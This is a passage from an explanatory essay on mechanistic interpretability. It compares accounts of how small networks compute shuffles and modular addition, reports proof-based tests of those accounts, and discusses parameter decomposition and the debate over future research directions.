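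- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because negative sums would then count as mismatches too. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The representation account doesn't predict the improvement from absolute values. The evidence for it from outputs also fits the coset account. The most familiar matrix for a shuffle has a 1 for each card's move and 0 elsewhere, so its trace is the number of cards that stay in place. The trace for ab combined with the reverse of c is therefore the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place. A network can compute this score by counting matches, without multiplying matrices.

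### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about single neurons but left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account allowed networks that would work badly. For example, the values from L could be 4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −4, with the opposite value from R in each place. Matching places would still cancel, but a mismatch between places 2 and 3 would give a sum of only 0.1 or −0.1, which is hard to tell from a match.

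Wu and colleagues filled this gap by describing the relations between neurons. In the simplest case, the network has a vector for each of the five cards, and the vectors are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Shuffling the cards rearranges the vectors in the same way. The network has a neuron (or a few that act as one) for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and all these neurons project onto the same direction.

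Because this structure makes the network treat all inputs alike, the correct answer in an ideal version wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Running that network once is therefore enough to prove that it is always right. A compact proof then only has to bound the difference between the ideal network and the trained one.

Wu and colleagues wrote proof programs based on their own account and on the coset account, and applied both to 100 trained networks:

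| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% average combines two very different groups of networks. The proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of them and nothing for most of the rest. Many networks in the second group turned out to lack neurons for some pairs of vectors, or to use different directions for different pairs. The failed proofs had shown that Wu and colleagues did not yet understand these networks.

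A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But they also weakened the evidence for the account. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset account, the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have ruled the account out, but their results only weakly support it.

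The new account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one of the two four-dimensional representations of the shuffles much more often than the other, which the number of dimensions could not explain. The representation learned more often needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

### Agreement at a coarser level

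McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unite the accounts of shuffling and modular addition. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and of 10 after division by 13. Numbers that leave the same remainder after division by the same number form a coset, so the answer is the one number in this range that is in both cosets.

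The theorem doesn't help when the modulus is a prime such as 59 or 113, because a prime can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets. For example, with a modulus of 7, a neuron that computes cos(2π × 2x/7) is positive for 0, 3 and 4 and negative for the other numbers. If we arrange the numbers around a circle in steps of 4 (0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3), the three positive ones are next to each other. This neuron only narrows down the answer, but neurons with other frequencies are positive for other groups of numbers, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap.

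If the frequencies are random, the number needed for one answer to score clearly higher than the rest provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons followed the same pattern. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

These findings give some content to an account that could otherwise be vacuous because it is so abstract. Finding approximate cosets adds little once we know that the neurons compute waves, because any neuron that computes a wave is positive on one. The prediction about the number of frequencies could have been wrong, and it does fail for perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn every possible frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes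 this, but they don't know why.

They also found that neurons in the first hidden layer usually add a wave in a to a wave in b, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with products of such waves. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, followed up on this. Suppose a neuron's two waves have the same phase φ. Its value before ReLU is then

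cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ.

This depends on a and b only through the sum of their positions on the circle, which is twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. All neurons with the same frequency and matching phases therefore carry the same two numbers, whatever their individual phases are.

In hundreds of trained networks, the phases usually matched closely with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock. In the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance and formed a disc, as in a pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

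This is good evidence that both kinds of transformer give their first hidden layer pizza-like information, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm throughout, because later layers can use identical activations differently. The disc alone does not explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different gradients in their two models.

The most stable finding about modular addition, and the one all the accounts build on, is that networks arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity across studies. Researchers came to agree on more when they moved from describing single neurons to describing groups of neurons with the same frequency, and then to a template that several mechanisms fit. But the template leaves out details that may matter, such as the pizza network's difficulty with opposite numbers, so the more detailed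 account is still needed to predict which sums a network is most likely to get wrong.

### Studying weights instead of activations

When a description of a network's activations fails, Bushnaq and Chughtai suggest decomposing its parameters instead, since two networks that use the same activations differently must have different later weights.

Since 2025, researchers have developed parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler components. They want only a few components to matter on any one input, so that removing the others leaves the output unchanged.

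Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is not enough to identify them. Take a layer that copies two numbers without changing them. We can split its weight matrix in at least two ways:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

The first split copies each number separately, and the second copies their average and their difference. For the input (3, 0), the first split needs one component and the second needs both. If at most one number is ever non-zero, a preference for few active components therefore favors the first split. If the two numbers are always equal, as in (3, 3), it favors the second, because the average alone is enough. Sparse dictionaries merge features that always occur together for much the same reason.

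In early tests, researchers recovered known mechanisms from small artificial networks. This is a sensible first check, since nobody knows the true components of a language model, but it doesn't show whether the approach works at the scale of a language model.

Weight-sparse training changes the network instead of the description, and it produced small circuits with recognisable parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. The largest language models have many thousands of times more. The later replication also questioned whether the circuits are faithful.

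Even a complete explanation of a weight-sparse model might not apply to an ordinary model with the same abilities. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, fixing the attention weights changed the gradients and the pattern of output scores, although the models with and without fixed weights learned the same task. Making a network easier to read may likewise change what it learns. This matters less if people use the sparse model itself, but it performs worse than an ordinary one.

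### Where should the search go next?

Researchers disagree about what to do with this record of partial success. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start with higher-level descriptions, based on patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than with neurons and circuits. They compare this to how meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which identifies such patterns and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest.

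Their best argument is that any explanation of a large model short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything in its terabytes of weights, including unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that if a short explanation were enough, the model could probably be much smaller. The modular addition network fits this argument, since a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what its more than 200,000 weights do.

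The equal-description test supports the argument about edge cases, but it also applies to higher-level descriptions. If we describe a model's state only by its position along an "honesty" direction, all states at the same position get the same description, no matter how differently the model behaves in them. The argument about edge cases is also about explaining a whole model, while a researcher may need to explain only one behaviour.

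Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor track record of methods that look for the components behind a model's behavior. In one of their examples, researchers spent months finding the components involved in a single task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. This is a reason to doubt that such methods will scale, but none of the obstruction results proves that they can't, because each covers only a particular class of descriptions.

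Sharkey and colleagues favour looking for a better decomposition. The strongest reason to agree with them is that researchers chose neurons, attention heads and sparse features largely because they were available or easy to compute, so evidence against these parts is not evidence against every way of dividing up a network. The work on shuffling also shows that a failed account can be close to a better one, since Wu and colleagues kept what both earlier accounts had found about single neurons and added the relations between neurons.

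But the group networks had advantages that language models lack. Their inputs were few enough to test completely, and mathematicians already understood the task. No theorem guarantees that a large model has a decomposition people can understand, or that it has only one. Researchers therefore need to state in advance what would make one decomposition better than another, such as shorter proofs or correct predictions about new interventions.

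In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards judging methods by their usefulness. That March, its researchers announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott, had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Such a test gives a clear result even if non-identifiability means that nobody knows which features are real.

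Passing a test shows only that a method works on inputs like those in the test. Like the linear probe in the pentagon example, a harmful-intent detector could fail on a request that combines familiar elements in a new way. Its developers therefore need to test it on unfamiliar combinations, and they can choose these much better if they know what the detector responds to.
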